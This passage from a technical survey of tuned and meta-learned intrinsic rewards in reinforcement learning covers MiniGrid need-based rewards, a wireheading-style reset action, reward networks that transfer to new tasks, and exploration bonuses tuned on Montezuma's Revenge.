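The two winners scored about the same, but they reward different things. The CMA-ES reward has positive weights on all four needs, and only the need for new views refills. A single pickup, drop or toggle empties the corresponding need for the rest of the episode, so the first pickup earns 0.632 × 0.5², or 0.16, the first drop 0.24 and the first toggle 0.10, and later ones earn nothing. The rewarded actions are steps toward a solution. The agent can carry only one object, so in UnlockPickup it has to drop the key before it can pick up the box.

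The random-search reward comes mostly from new views and the first toggle, which earns 0.10. Pickups earn less than 0.01 in total, and each drop lowers the agent's reward by up to 0.003.

Metoyer had predicted that the CMA-ES reward would beat the random-search reward on both tuning tasks. With 20 runs per task, neither test found a significant difference, though this does not prove that the two rewards are equally good.

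Random search may have kept up because only a few choices mattered. Candidates with positive weights on pickups and toggles scored higher on average, as did those without refill on these two needs. About one random draw in 16 has all four of these features, so 120 draws should include seven or eight such rewards. This explanation is an after-the-fact reading of the search records.

### The held-out task

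Metoyer chose the held-out task by a rule fixed in advance. Agents with no searched reward had to score between 0.05 and 0.85 on it, so that it would be neither too hard nor too easy. Of four candidate tasks, only KeyCorridorS3R2 passed, with a score of 0.053. In the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* tasks, the agent has to pick up an object behind a locked door. The key is in another room, and the agent is not told which one.

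The final evaluation ran each reward 20 times on each task. The baselines were the task reward alone, the task reward with a small bonus for views that are new in the episode, and a "satiation" reward that Metoyer designed by hand for an earlier paper.

| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey-8x8 (tuning) | UnlockPickup (tuning) | KeyCorridorS3R2 (held out) | Held-out runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
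| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Random-search reward | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| CMA-ES reward | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Satiation reward | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The CMA-ES reward beat the first three on the held-out task, and all three differences were statistically significant. It transferred in the sense that agents with it succeeded fairly often on a task where agents without it almost never did. However, only four of the 20 runs reached a success rate of at least 90% at the end of training, the threshold for counting as solved.

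On the fresh seeds, the random-search reward scored higher than the other searched reward, 0.632 against 0.596. A designer who kept only the top scorer would therefore have kept the one that did worse on the new task.

The satiation reward had an advantage on the held-out task because Metoyer set it to count only the events that mattered there, which were picking up the key and opening the door that was locked at the start. On the other two tasks, it counted any pickup and the opening of any door. It still did well on DoorKey-8x8, but it did much worse than the CMA-ES reward on UnlockPickup. Its needs all refill, which may have lowered its score on UnlockPickup, since refill on pickups and toggles was associated with lower scores in the search.

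Metoyer suggests that the gap between 0.457 and 0.768 arises because KeyCorridorS3R2 has several doors. Each tuning task has only one, so the first door an agent opens is always the right one. In KeyCorridorS3R2, the agent has to open the door of the room with the key and later the locked door. Under the CMA-ES reward, the agent receives the whole door bonus for the first door it opens, so opening the locked door earns nothing extra. Under the satiation reward, only opening the locked door relieves the need, so the bonus is still available.

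Nobody has tested this explanation. The saved records do not include door events, and the satiation reward differs from the CMA-ES reward in both its events and its refill. The choice of event seems more likely to be the cause, because a need that only the locked door can relieve would stay available even without refilling. The explanation also cannot account for the gap between the two searched rewards, since one toggle uses up the reward for the door in both.

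All the evidence on transfer comes from this one task, where the agent needs a key to open a door, as in the tuning tasks. A task without keys or doors would be a harder test. Metoyer recommends tuning on tasks that differ more in structure, such as ones with several doors or distracting objects.

### An action that empties every need

MiniGrid agents have seven actions, and the seventh, "done", has no effect in these tasks. Metoyer changed it to set all four needs to zero, so using it earns the agent the whole current drive as reward. With the CMA-ES reward, using it on the first step earns 0.64. Because this reward was positive, the pre-registered prediction was that learning would collapse.

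Metoyer trained new agents with the CMA-ES reward on DoorKey-8x8. They averaged 0.829 without the reset action, and all 20 runs solved the task, but with the reset action they averaged 0.136 and four runs solved it. Agents trained with the task reward alone had averaged 0.286. Comparing the agents that had the reset action with these was not among the planned tests and involves different seeds, but it suggests that an intrinsic reward the agent can trigger at will is worse than no intrinsic reward.

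An agent is wireheading when it gets reward by tampering with its own reward signal. Arithmetically, pressing the button does not earn more than solving the task, so higher reward can't explain why a reward-maximising agent would give up on the task.

### Why solving still earns more

As with potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel in the sum over an episode. Without discounting, the total is V₀ − V_T, the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. With a discount factor γ, the sum over an episode of T steps is

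G = V₀ − (1 − γ)(V₁ + γV₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²V_(T−1)) − γᵀ⁻¹V_T

If all the weights are positive, every term after V₀ lowers the total, so G can never exceed V₀. Resetting does not change this, because it only moves the needs to another permitted value. Some curiosity rewards have no such upper limit, for example when an agent can keep watching a television that shows random images.

The formula nearly matches potential-based shaping with −V as the potential, as Yoshida and colleagues also note. The difference is a small penalty of (1 − γ)V′ per step, where V′ is the drive after the step. Because of this penalty and the needs still unmet at the end of an episode, the shaping theorem does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

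Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, therefore checked the optimum directly for the satiation reward. That reward has three needs, each with weight 1, so its ceiling is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. If the agent does not solve the task, it gets no task reward, so its total return for the episode is at most 0.75, however often it presses the button. If some solution earns more than 0.75, every optimal policy has to solve the task.

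Metoyer used a computer search to find the shortest solution to each of 200 random layouts of DoorKey-8x8 and 200 of KeyCorridorS3R1, a smaller relative of the held-out task, then added up the rewards along each solution. At every refill rate used in training, every layout had a solution that earned more than 0.75. At the fastest rate, needs grew so quickly that the shortest path earned 0.75 or less on 35 of the DoorKey layouts, but dropping the key and picking it up again once raised the return to at least 0.966. In the settings with a reset, the best paths Metoyer tried involved pressing the button once or twice before solving the task, and earned at least 1.462.

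The same holds for the CMA-ES reward, according to a rough calculation that is not Metoyer's. An agent that doesn't solve the task earns at most 0.64 in an episode. The DoorKey layout that needs the most steps can be solved in 26. An agent that presses the button once and then follows that solution earns 0.64 from the press, loses less than 0.01 as the need for new views refills, and gets a discounted task reward of about 0.74. Its total is about 1.37, more than twice the most it could earn without solving the task.

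So the collapse is a failure of learning. The policy that collects the most reward does well on the designer's objective, but the agents do not find it. Metoyer made the check after the experiments, and it applies to an agent that sees the whole grid. The PPO agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch in front of them, and the best policy for that view might be different. But agents with the same view solved the task in most runs without the reset, and the agents that had the reset could have ignored it.

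### What the agents learned instead

Metoyer trained agents with the satiation reward in four settings on DoorKey-8x8, with 20 runs per setting. The agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. On KeyCorridorS3R1, they solved the task in all 20 runs without the reset action and in none with it.

The agents' choices stayed close to random, and they did not learn to press the button constantly. They reached the key in 73–92% of episodes but opened the door in at most 17%. At the end of training they pressed the button on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, compared with 14% for a purely random agent. When replayed on the 200 layouts, they collected 93–96% of the maximum intrinsic reward but less than half of the total reward that the best solutions earn.

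Metoyer's explanation is that an untrained agent, choosing at random among seven actions, presses reset about 91 times in a full episode of 640 steps, which is enough to keep every need close to zero. The agent then earns nearly the maximum reward before it has learned anything. Picking up the key no longer earns it much, because there is hardly any need left to relieve.

This explains why the intrinsic reward stops helping, but not why these agents did worse than agents with the task reward alone. With the same learner settings, 11 of 20 runs solved DoorKey-8x8 with the task reward alone, 20 of 20 with the satiation reward and no reset, and 1 of 20 with the satiation reward and the reset. Metoyer suggests that the frequent rewards for pressing drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal, because PPO rescales its learning signal within each small batch of experience.

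The training records are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Agents reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs with the reset, typically within the first 30,000 of two million steps. Of the 77 runs in which agents reached the goal but later failed, only seven showed partial learning followed by a decline. In most runs, the agents reached the goal by chance and never learned to repeat it. Turning off the rescaling was inconclusive because agents then failed even with the task reward alone. Metoyer also used only one setting for PPO's bonus for varied actions, and that setting could strongly affect agents that never stop acting at random.

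Penalizing each button press restored learning when the penalty was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs solved the task, and with a penalty of 0.1 or 1, all 20 did. On a simplified grid, the optimal policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer had predicted that PPO would keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and solve the task in only about three runs, so the penalty worked much better than expected. But learning was slower than without the button, with an average score of 0.601 at a penalty of 0.1 compared with 0.901.

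Training also went wrong without a button when needs refilled quickly. On DoorKey-8x8, some agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up, which relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum. None of the 20 runs ended this way at a refill rate of 1/160 per step, but nine did at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. On KeyCorridorS3R1, none did at any of the three rates tested, up to 1/20. Turning off PPO's rescaling also stopped this behavior on DoorKey-8x8, at the two rates where Metoyer tried it. Like pressing the button, the behavior earned far less reward than solving the task. How well a need-based reward worked therefore depended on the task and on one setting of the learner, even when the optimal policy solved the task in every case.

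Adjusting an intrinsic reward so that the optimal policy stays optimal may help less against failures of this kind. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) tested a method that can adjust any intrinsic reward this way, using three intrinsic rewards in MiniGrid. The method reduced reward hacking, where agents exploit the bonus instead of playing well, in only some scenarios.

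### What the search had no chance to reject

The search could not favour rewards that resist the reset, because it never tested any candidate with the reset action available. As Metoyer puts it, a selection environment "can only select against failures it contains".

Tuning can leave the reward for using the reset undetermined. Suppose two candidates differ only in the weight of their drop need, which is 1 in the first and −1 in the second, and that this need has a relief of 0 and no refill in both. The need then stays at 0.5 for the whole episode, so its weight never affects the reward in the tuning tasks, and the two candidates train identical agents and get identical scores. Once the reset exists, emptying that need adds 0.25 to the reward for the agent's first press under the first candidate and subtracts 0.25 under the second. If the remaining weights sum to less than 1, the first press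 gives the agent a negative reward under the second candidate, much as if the designer had added a penalty for it.

Metoyer recommends adding a reset, and any other exploit the designer can foresee, to the tuning environments. A search could then distinguish these two candidates. Nobody has run that search yet, so it is unclear whether it would find a reward that discourages pressing and still helps PPO learn. The reset may also have been an unusually easy exploit to find, since the agent could trigger it at any time with a single action and without penalty.

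## Meta-learned rewards and curiosity programs on new agents and tasks

The drives that Metoyer searched over had only twelve numbers each. Rewards written as neural networks or short programs can express much more, and they provide the strongest evidence that a tuned reward can work outside its tuning environments. They have kept working with new actions, new learners and very different simulated bodies. There is much less evidence that they work when the goal changes.

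Researchers find these rewards by meta-learning, which uses many training runs to learn something that improves later runs, in this case the reward function.

### A reward network trained over many lifetimes

The reward function in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) is a recurrent neural network, which has a memory that it updates at every step. The network takes in the agent's whole history, including states, actions, task rewards and the ends of episodes, and outputs a number. That number is the only reward the agent learns from.

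Each lifetime starts with a random policy and lasts for many episodes. The network's score is the total task reward that the agent collects in its lifetime. Instead of testing thousands of candidates, Zheng and colleagues calculated how a small change in the network's weights, η, would change this score. The agent updates its policy weights, θ, by policy gradient, which makes an action more likely if a lot of intrinsic reward followed it. So η affects θ, θ affects the agent's actions, and the actions affect the task reward. The chain rule combines these effects:

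∇_η J = 𝔼[G · ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) · ∇_η θ]

The last factor measures how the policy weights would change if the intrinsic rewards changed slightly. The middle factor measures how those weights affect the probability of the action the agent took, and G is the task reward the agent received over the rest of its lifetime. So if visiting an object early on led to high task reward later, the update strengthens the intrinsic rewards that made the visit more likely.

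Following this chain through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so Zheng and colleagues stopped after five and trained a second network to estimate the task reward still to come. They ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward network 200,000 times.

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) had already used the chain rule in this way. The method trained the reward and the policy together on a single task and added the intrinsic reward to the task reward. It improved performance on most of 15 Atari games, but each reward was used only in the game where it was learned, so the experiment did not test transfer.

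### What the reward does in Random ABC

The main transfer tests used a gridworld called Random ABC, a 5 × 5 room with three objects, A, B and C. An episode ends when the agent reaches an object or after ten steps, and a lifetime has 50 episodes. Each object keeps the same value for the whole lifetime, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 for A, −0.5 to 0 for B, and 0 to 0.5 for C.

B is never worth visiting, but A may be better or worse than C. A good strategy is to try A and C once each and then keep going to the better one. The better of the two is worth 0.396 on average, so this strategy earns about 0 + 0.25 + 48 × 0.396, or 19.3, in a lifetime. An agent that always goes to C earns 12.5. These figures are from a rough calculation, not from Zheng and colleagues.

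The learned reward led agents close to this strategy. It encouraged visits to A and C in the first few episodes, then to whichever had yielded more reward, and it discouraged visits to B throughout. The reward network keeps a record of which objects the agent tried in earlier episodes, which an ordinary learner can't access during an episode. When Zheng and colleagues restricted the network's input to the current step, performance fell sharply.

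### New moves and a new learner

Zheng and colleagues then used the finished reward to train three kinds of new agent. For the first, the left and right actions were swapped, as were up and down. The second had four additional diagonal moves. The third learned by Q-learning, although the reward had been tuned with actor-critic agents, a family that includes A2C.

They compared the reward with two ways of transferring a policy. RL² trains a recurrent policy over many lifetimes so that it explores and adapts without further weight updates. MAML learns a starting policy that a few updates can adapt to a new task.

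| Change in Random ABC | New agents with the learned reward | Transferred policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Start slowly, end about level with RL² | RL² does best overall; MAML starts well but does worse than the learned reward |
| Reversed moves | Still learn well | RL² and MAML do poorly |
| Added diagonal moves | Still learn well | Cannot be used |
| Q-learning instead of actor-critic | Still learn well | Cannot be used |

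The policies fail when the moves are reversed because they still choose "left" to go left. The reward depends on where the agent ends up, so a new agent can learn which action takes it there.

The result with Q-learning is encouraging, given how badly hand-tuned rewards transferred between learners in Hungry Thirsty. But it covers only one pair of learners on an easy problem, where no object is more than eight moves away. When a reward points to the right object almost at once, differences between learners may matter little.

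### Knowing what to do and knowing how

Zheng and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing knowledge of what the agent should try to achieve, captured by a reward, from knowledge of how to achieve it, captured by a policy. A reward is slow to help because the agent must first learn from it, whereas RL² agents can already navigate when a lifetime begins. But the reward remains useful when the actions or the learner change, as long as the goal stays the same.

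The distinction fits the experiments well, but it holds less clearly for tuned rewards in general. With P23's reward in Hungry Thirsty, a longer walk was enough to change what the agent pursued, even though the goal stayed the same. Reversing the moves in Random ABC changes no distances, and diagonal moves only shorten them, so neither change in dynamics tested the effect of a longer walk.

The tests also kept the same three objects and the same ranges of values. Suppose A and B exchanged ranges, so that B could be worth up to 1 and A was never worth more than 0. An agent that followed the reward would try A, try C and then stay with C, collecting about 12 per lifetime instead of 19.3. As long as the agent never visits B, its history is one that could have occurred during tuning, so the network gives the same rewards it gave then, including those that steer the agent away from B.

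### Two untested predictions

The same reasoning leads to predictions for two of the other worlds in which Zheng and colleagues trained rewards, but the 2020 experiments tested neither prediction.

Empty Rooms has four rooms and one invisible goal, which stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encourages the agent to search unvisited places until it finds the goal, and then to return there without exploring further. This is the right behaviour when there is only one goal, and it gave the learned reward an advantage over a standard exploration bonus, which kept drawing agents away from the goal after they had found it.

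If there are two invisible goals, the reward will probably make the agent stop exploring too soon. Once the agent has found one goal, its history looks the same as it would in a world with a single goal, so the network will reward it for going back. The agent could still find the second goal by accident, but the reward won't encourage it to search.

If both goals are worth the same, stopping early costs at most some extra walking. If the second is worth five times as much, the cost can be large. With n episodes left, a search that earns nothing for k episodes and then finds the better goal is worthwhile when

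5(n − k) > n, that is, k < 0.8n.

With 190 episodes left, the agent should therefore be willing to spend up to 152 of them searching.

The second prediction concerns Non-stationary ABC, where object A is worth 1 or −1, object C is worth the opposite, and the two values swap every 250 episodes in a 1,000-episode lifetime. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward starts to penalise the agent for going to the currently best object. This makes the policy more random, so the agent adapts quickly to the swap.

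If the swaps came every 400 episodes, the first penalty should still arrive just before episode 250, because the history up to then is the same as in tuning. The agent would begin to abandon the better object 150 episodes too early. Each visit to the wrong object would lower its reward by 2, from 1 to −1.

The outcome depends on how the network tracks the swaps. At one extreme, it infers the starting values from the first few task rewards, then uses only the episode count, and so would favour the wrong object in 600 of the 1,000 episodes. At the other, it detects from the task rewards that the values have not changed, and the agent loses only a few episodes each time the network wrongly predicts a swap. This milder outcome is plausible because the network receives the task rewards, but training with a fixed period did little to favour using them over the count.

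### Robot tasks of a new kind

*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) later tested learned rewards on goals of a different kind. It also used a recurrent reward network, but trained that network by reinforcement learning, with the rewards it gives as its actions. This avoids calculating gradients through the agent's learning. The agents were simulated robot arms from the MetaWorld benchmark, and each learned by PPO for only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes.

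Three of the benchmarks each used one kind of task: reaching a position, closing a door or pressing a button. The reward was tuned on 50 variations of the task and tested on 50 others, with different positions of the goal or object. Success rates did not fall on the new variations. They were higher than with MetaWorld's hand-designed rewards, even though the learned reward received only a sparse success signal during testing.

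A fourth benchmark, ML10, has ten kinds of task for tuning, such as opening a window or pushing a puck, and five others for testing, such as pulling a lever or placing a puck on a shelf. The learned reward still helped random policies improve on the test tasks, but they succeeded considerably less often than on the tuning tasks.

This suggests that learned rewards transfer much more easily to new positions than to new kinds of task. However, Pappalardo and colleagues compared learned and hand-designed rewards only on the three single-task benchmarks, so some of the drop on ML10 may be because its test tasks are harder. The results for learned rewards also come from only three training runs per benchmark.

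### Curiosity written as a program

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, obtained wider transfer by searching over programs instead of network weights. Each program calculates an intrinsic reward from the agent's experience, using at most seven operations. The building blocks include neural networks, memory buffers and nearest-neighbour lookups. After removing duplicates and programs that could not work, Alet and colleagues had about 52,000 candidates. They tried 26,000, using a simple predictor to pick the promising ones first. The search took 13 days of processing time on a single graphics chip.

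The tuning task was a small gridworld shown to the agent as an image. It had no task reward, and a program's score was the number of different cells the agent visited in its lifetime of 2,500 steps. The search therefore selected programs that made the agent explore, without testing whether exploration would help with any particular goal.

The best program, FAST, uses only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the resulting state, and gives the agent a large reward when the network's predictions for the old and new states are very different. In effect, the agent is rewarded for moving between places where it tends to act differently. An agent might be able to exploit this by going back and forth between two such places, but in the grid environment used for tuning, it explored widely.

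To use these programs on tasks with rewards of their own, Alet and colleagues searched for a way to combine the two signals. If i is the intrinsic reward, r the task reward and t/T the fraction of the lifetime that has passed, the best formula was

combined reward = [(1 + i − t/T)·i + (t/T)·r] / (1 + i)

For small i, this shifts gradually from almost pure curiosity at the start to almost pure task reward at the end.

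"Meta-learning curiosity algorithms" tested the top 2,000 programs from its gridworld search on Lunar Lander and on Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-jointed arm. Both tasks give the agent lists of numbers instead of images and have lifetimes at least 15 times as long as in the gridworld. Of the programs that led the agent to visit more than 400 cells in the gridworld, more than 90% also did well on each of the new tasks.

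The 16 best programs went on to two simulated walking robots, Ant and Hopper, with continuous movements and lifetimes of 500,000 steps. Alet and colleagues compared them with three published curiosity methods and with weak baselines, which gave a constant or random intrinsic reward. The table shows the average reward per episode as a range of one standard deviation around the mean:

| Intrinsic reward | Ant | Hopper |
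|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Programs found by the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

A search that used one small gridworld found curiosity programs that worked about as well as expert-designed ones on robots unlike anything in that environment. The new programs beat the published methods on the gridworld and Acrobot and matched them on the other three tasks.

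The comparison has some limitations. Lunar Lander was not fully held out, because Alet and colleagues had tuned the combining formula on it. Each program had only two trials per robot. The baselines also used that formula, so even the zero-curiosity baseline received the task reward multiplied by t/T, which is near zero early on. The table therefore does not show whether curiosity beats the plain task reward.

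The programs transferred so well partly because their networks start untrained in every new environment. A program specifies which networks to build and what they should predict, and the same program builds an image-processing network for the grid and an ordinary one for a robot's joint positions. It carries over a general method for finding things to explore, while the reward network from Random ABC also carries over what it has learned about particular objects. A program therefore can't transfer a wrong value for object B, but it also gives an agent no reason to avoid B until the agent has tried it.

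### Discovered learning rules and wider tuning sets

Some researchers have used meta-learning to find the update rule, which determines how an agent changes its policy after receiving rewards. The rewards still come from the task. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) uses a recurrent network as the rule. The network takes as input the rewards, the probabilities of the chosen actions and some of the agent's predictions. It does not receive the states or the actions themselves, so it cannot favour a particular object. A poor update rule may prevent an agent from learning a task, but it does not replace the task's reward with another.

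The researchers tuned this rule on 15 toy environments, mostly small gridworlds, and then used it to train agents on Atari games, where the agents exceeded human performance on 14 games. The rule beat A2C on most of the toy environments and a few Atari games but was weaker than A2C on Atari overall. Rules tuned on more toy environments reached human level on more Atari games. Adding simple chains of choices with delayed rewards to the tuning environments also helped considerably.

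*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a much larger project, tuned one rule on 57 Atari games and a second on 103 environments, which included those games and two further collections. The first rule worked on both collections without having been tuned on them. The project also tested both rules on three unseen games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Performance improved with the number, diversity and complexity of the tuning environments, and with the amount of experience.

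These results make it plausible that wider tuning would also help intrinsic rewards, but they don't show it directly, because a reward has to transfer information about what to pursue. The 2025 review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* says the effect of meta-learned components, including intrinsic rewards, is unknown on tasks outside the tuning distribution, and that what they learned is sometimes harmful there.

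There is some theory on how much a shift can cost. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the gap between an agent's average return on the tuning tasks and on new ones. For rewards between 0 and 1, one term of the bound is

√(2D) / (1 − γ)

D measures how far the two sets of tasks differ in their starting states, dynamics and rewards. It does not shrink when the designer adds more tasks from the same tuning distribution. A second result covers new tasks that are a subset of the tuning tasks. In that case, adding weakly related tasks helps little and can make the guarantee worse.

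The bound limits how bad transfer can be, but it is often too loose to predict how well a reward will transfer. Returns cannot differ by more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is uninformative once D reaches 0.5. If moves always succeed, reversing them makes D infinite, because every outcome that was certain during tuning becomes impossible. Yet the reward from Random ABC transferred well to reversed moves.

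As with the reset action in MiniGrid, tuning on more environments can correct a reward only if its flaw hurts the agent in some of the added ones. In Empty Rooms, a designer could add thousands of room layouts with one goal each, and the best reward would still stop exploration at the first goal. Adding lifetimes with a second, more valuable goal would lower the return of agents that stop there.

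## Exploration bonuses tuned on Montezuma's Revenge

Learned update rules worked better on new games when researchers had tuned them on more environments. But for several years, researchers tuned exploration bonuses for Atari games on a single game, Montezuma's Revenge, and then used the same settings on others. The bonuses greatly raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge, but on other games they hurt about as often as they helped.

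### Why this game became the test

The Arcade Learning Environment lets agents play about 60 Atari 2600 games. The agent sees the screen, and its task reward comes from the points it scores. Many agents explore by ε-greedy action selection, acting at random with a small probability ε and otherwise taking the action they currently rate highest. In most games, random moves soon score some points, so the agent has something to learn from.

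Random actions rarely earn a reward in Montezuma's Revenge. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and the player needs keys to open some of the doors. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. An agent that moves at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

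Most published agents averaged close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge until Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, added a bonus for unfamiliar screens. Within 50 million frames, their agent learned to get through 15 rooms, and by 100 million frames one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points. They also listed seven games with sparse rewards as especially hard to explore: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. Later researchers concentrated on Montezuma's Revenge and normally tuned a bonus there before trying it on the other six.

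### Two measures of novelty

The simplest exploration bonus gives the agent a reward of 1/√N on its Nth visit to a state. This fails in video games because screens rarely repeat exactly, so almost every screen counts as new. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which also rises when the agent sees similar screens.

The pseudo-count comes from a density model, a program that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability it assigns to a screen just before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability it would assign just after. If the model were counting visits, ρ would equal N/n, for N visits out of n, and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives

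N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model assigns a screen a probability ρ of 0.02. If seeing the screen once more raises ρ to 0.03, its pseudo-count is about 2 and the bonus is about 0.7. If it raises ρ only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196 and the bonus is about 0.07, because the model has little left to learn about a familiar screen.

Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation (RND), which computes its bonus with two neural networks and no density model. The first network has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the squared prediction error, which is usually small on screens like those the agent has often seen and large on new ones.

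With either bonus, the agent learns from the mixed reward

r = r_task + λ · r_bonus

The weight λ sets how many points a unit of novelty is worth. At λ = 0 the agent optimizes only for the score, and when λ is very large it optimizes almost only for novelty.

Burda and colleagues trained PPO agents with RND for 1.97 billion frames. In Montezuma's Revenge the agents averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO alone and 4,753 for human players. Agents that received no task reward still found more than half of the rooms. They also scored points, because reaching new rooms requires picking up keys and opening doors, which both earn points. Novelty and points go together unusually well in this game, so a novelty bonus tuned on it looks more effective than it would in most other games.

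Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the exploration bonus and the game's score reward different behavior once the agent has collected the points it can reliably get. At that point, Burda and colleagues' agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped on and off disappearing bridges, possibly because dangerous moments are rare in an agent's experience and so continue to produce a bonus. The agents also seldom finished the level, which requires saving two keys for the last two doors instead of opening nearer doors for immediate points. The bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points.

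### One learner on all the games

By 2019, researchers had tested each new bonus with a different learner and training length, and often on a different version of the game, so nobody could tell what the bonus itself had contributed. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) therefore used the same learner for every bonus: Rainbow, a Q-learning agent that combines several improvements to the older DQN. The fuller version, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), first published at a conference in 2020, extended the comparison to 60 games.

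They tested RND, pseudo-counts from two density models, and ICM, which rewards an agent when it fails to predict the consequences of its actions. They also tested NoisyNets, which makes the agent explore by adding noise to its network's weights and pays no bonus. Each agent played for 200 million frames, about 39 days at normal speed, with five runs per game. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and left Rainbow's own settings alone. The pseudo-counts in the table use the simpler density model, called CTS:

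| Game | ε-greedy only | RND | Pseudo-counts | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge (tuning) | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar (hard) | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye (hard) | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 4,340 |
| Solaris (hard) | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 3,025 |
| Venture (hard) | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,646 |
| Asterix (easy) | 17,337 | 18,773 | 14,856 | 42,993 |
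| Seaquest (easy) | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders (easy) | 4,172 | 3,232 | 2,229 | 9,719 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the tuning game, RND and pseudo-counts scored more than six times as much as ε-greedy exploration. In the other hard games, including Pitfall! and Freeway, no bonus was clearly better than ε-greedy, and in Gravitar all of them were worse. Some of these scores are very noisy. In Private Eye, for example, pseudo-counts from the second density model averaged 26,765 points after 100 million frames but 12,211 after 200 million, so the ranking of the methods in that game is unreliable.

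Over the full set, RND's final average score was higher than ε-greedy's in 25 games, lower in 34, and tied in one. Many of the differences are tiny, but a few are large. In Chopper Command, RND scored 2,675 against 12,578 for ε-greedy, while in Yars' Revenge it scored 56,794 against 44,143. Taïga and colleagues did not find even the tradeoff they had hoped for, in which the bonuses would lower scores in easy games but raise them in hard ones.

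When both used the same learner, RND did no better on Montezuma's Revenge than the older pseudo-counts. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that its own new bonus beat RND only when the game repeated the agent's previous action more often than usual. Much of the apparent progress on the game between 2016 and 2019 therefore probably came from better learners and longer training.

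### Whether the tuning was to blame

Taïga and colleagues tested whether the bonuses only needed different weights by retuning RND and pseudo-counts on five easier games: Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout. Scores rose in some of these games. In Seaquest, the advantage of pseudo-counts over ε-greedy grew from 120% to 140%. But neither bonus did better on easy games outside the new tuning set, and both were still far ahead of ε-greedy in Montezuma's Revenge.

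This suggests that the problem lies in the bonuses as well as their weights, but the test was weaker than it looks. The second search chose λ = 0.00005 for RND, the same weight as the first, so RND's settings did not change. For both bonuses, the chosen weight was the smallest that Taïga and colleagues tried in the second search. A smaller weight might have done less damage in easy games, and a weight of zero would have matched ε-greedy exactly.

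Besides choosing the weight λ, researchers spent years inventing bonuses and publishing the ones that did well in Montezuma's Revenge. This selection was also a form of tuning, and adjusting λ cannot undo it.

When Taïga and colleagues extended training to a billion frames, scores in most of the hard games levelled off or fell, and only RND kept improving in Montezuma's Revenge. However, they had chosen the settings for runs of 200 million frames and expected that tuning for the longer runs would help.

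### How much depends on the learner

Using the same learner throughout isolates the effect of the bonus, but only for that learner. Rainbow replays surprising experiences more often, so it can learn a lot from a rare success. Taïga and colleagues suggest that this may make a bonus unnecessary. They also used RND without Burda and colleagues' additions, such as separate value estimates for the bonus and the task reward.

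Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, repeated the comparison with PPO on 61 games, using the single weight that worked best overall. A randomly chosen run with RND had a 0.49 probability of outscoring a randomly chosen run without it on the same game. The average benefit was again about zero, and RND again helped a lot in some games and hurt a lot in others.

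The next table shows how RND changed the score in three experiments. The Rainbow figures are from Taïga and colleagues. The first PPO column is from Burda and colleagues and the second is from Chen and colleagues, who trained for about 49 million frames, and twice that in Montezuma's Revenge.

| Game | Rainbow, without → with RND | PPO, long training | PPO, short training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 → 5,199 | 2,497 → 8,152 | 0.2 → 2,280 |
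| Venture | 1,592 → 1,555 | 0 → 1,859 | 102 → 1,150 |
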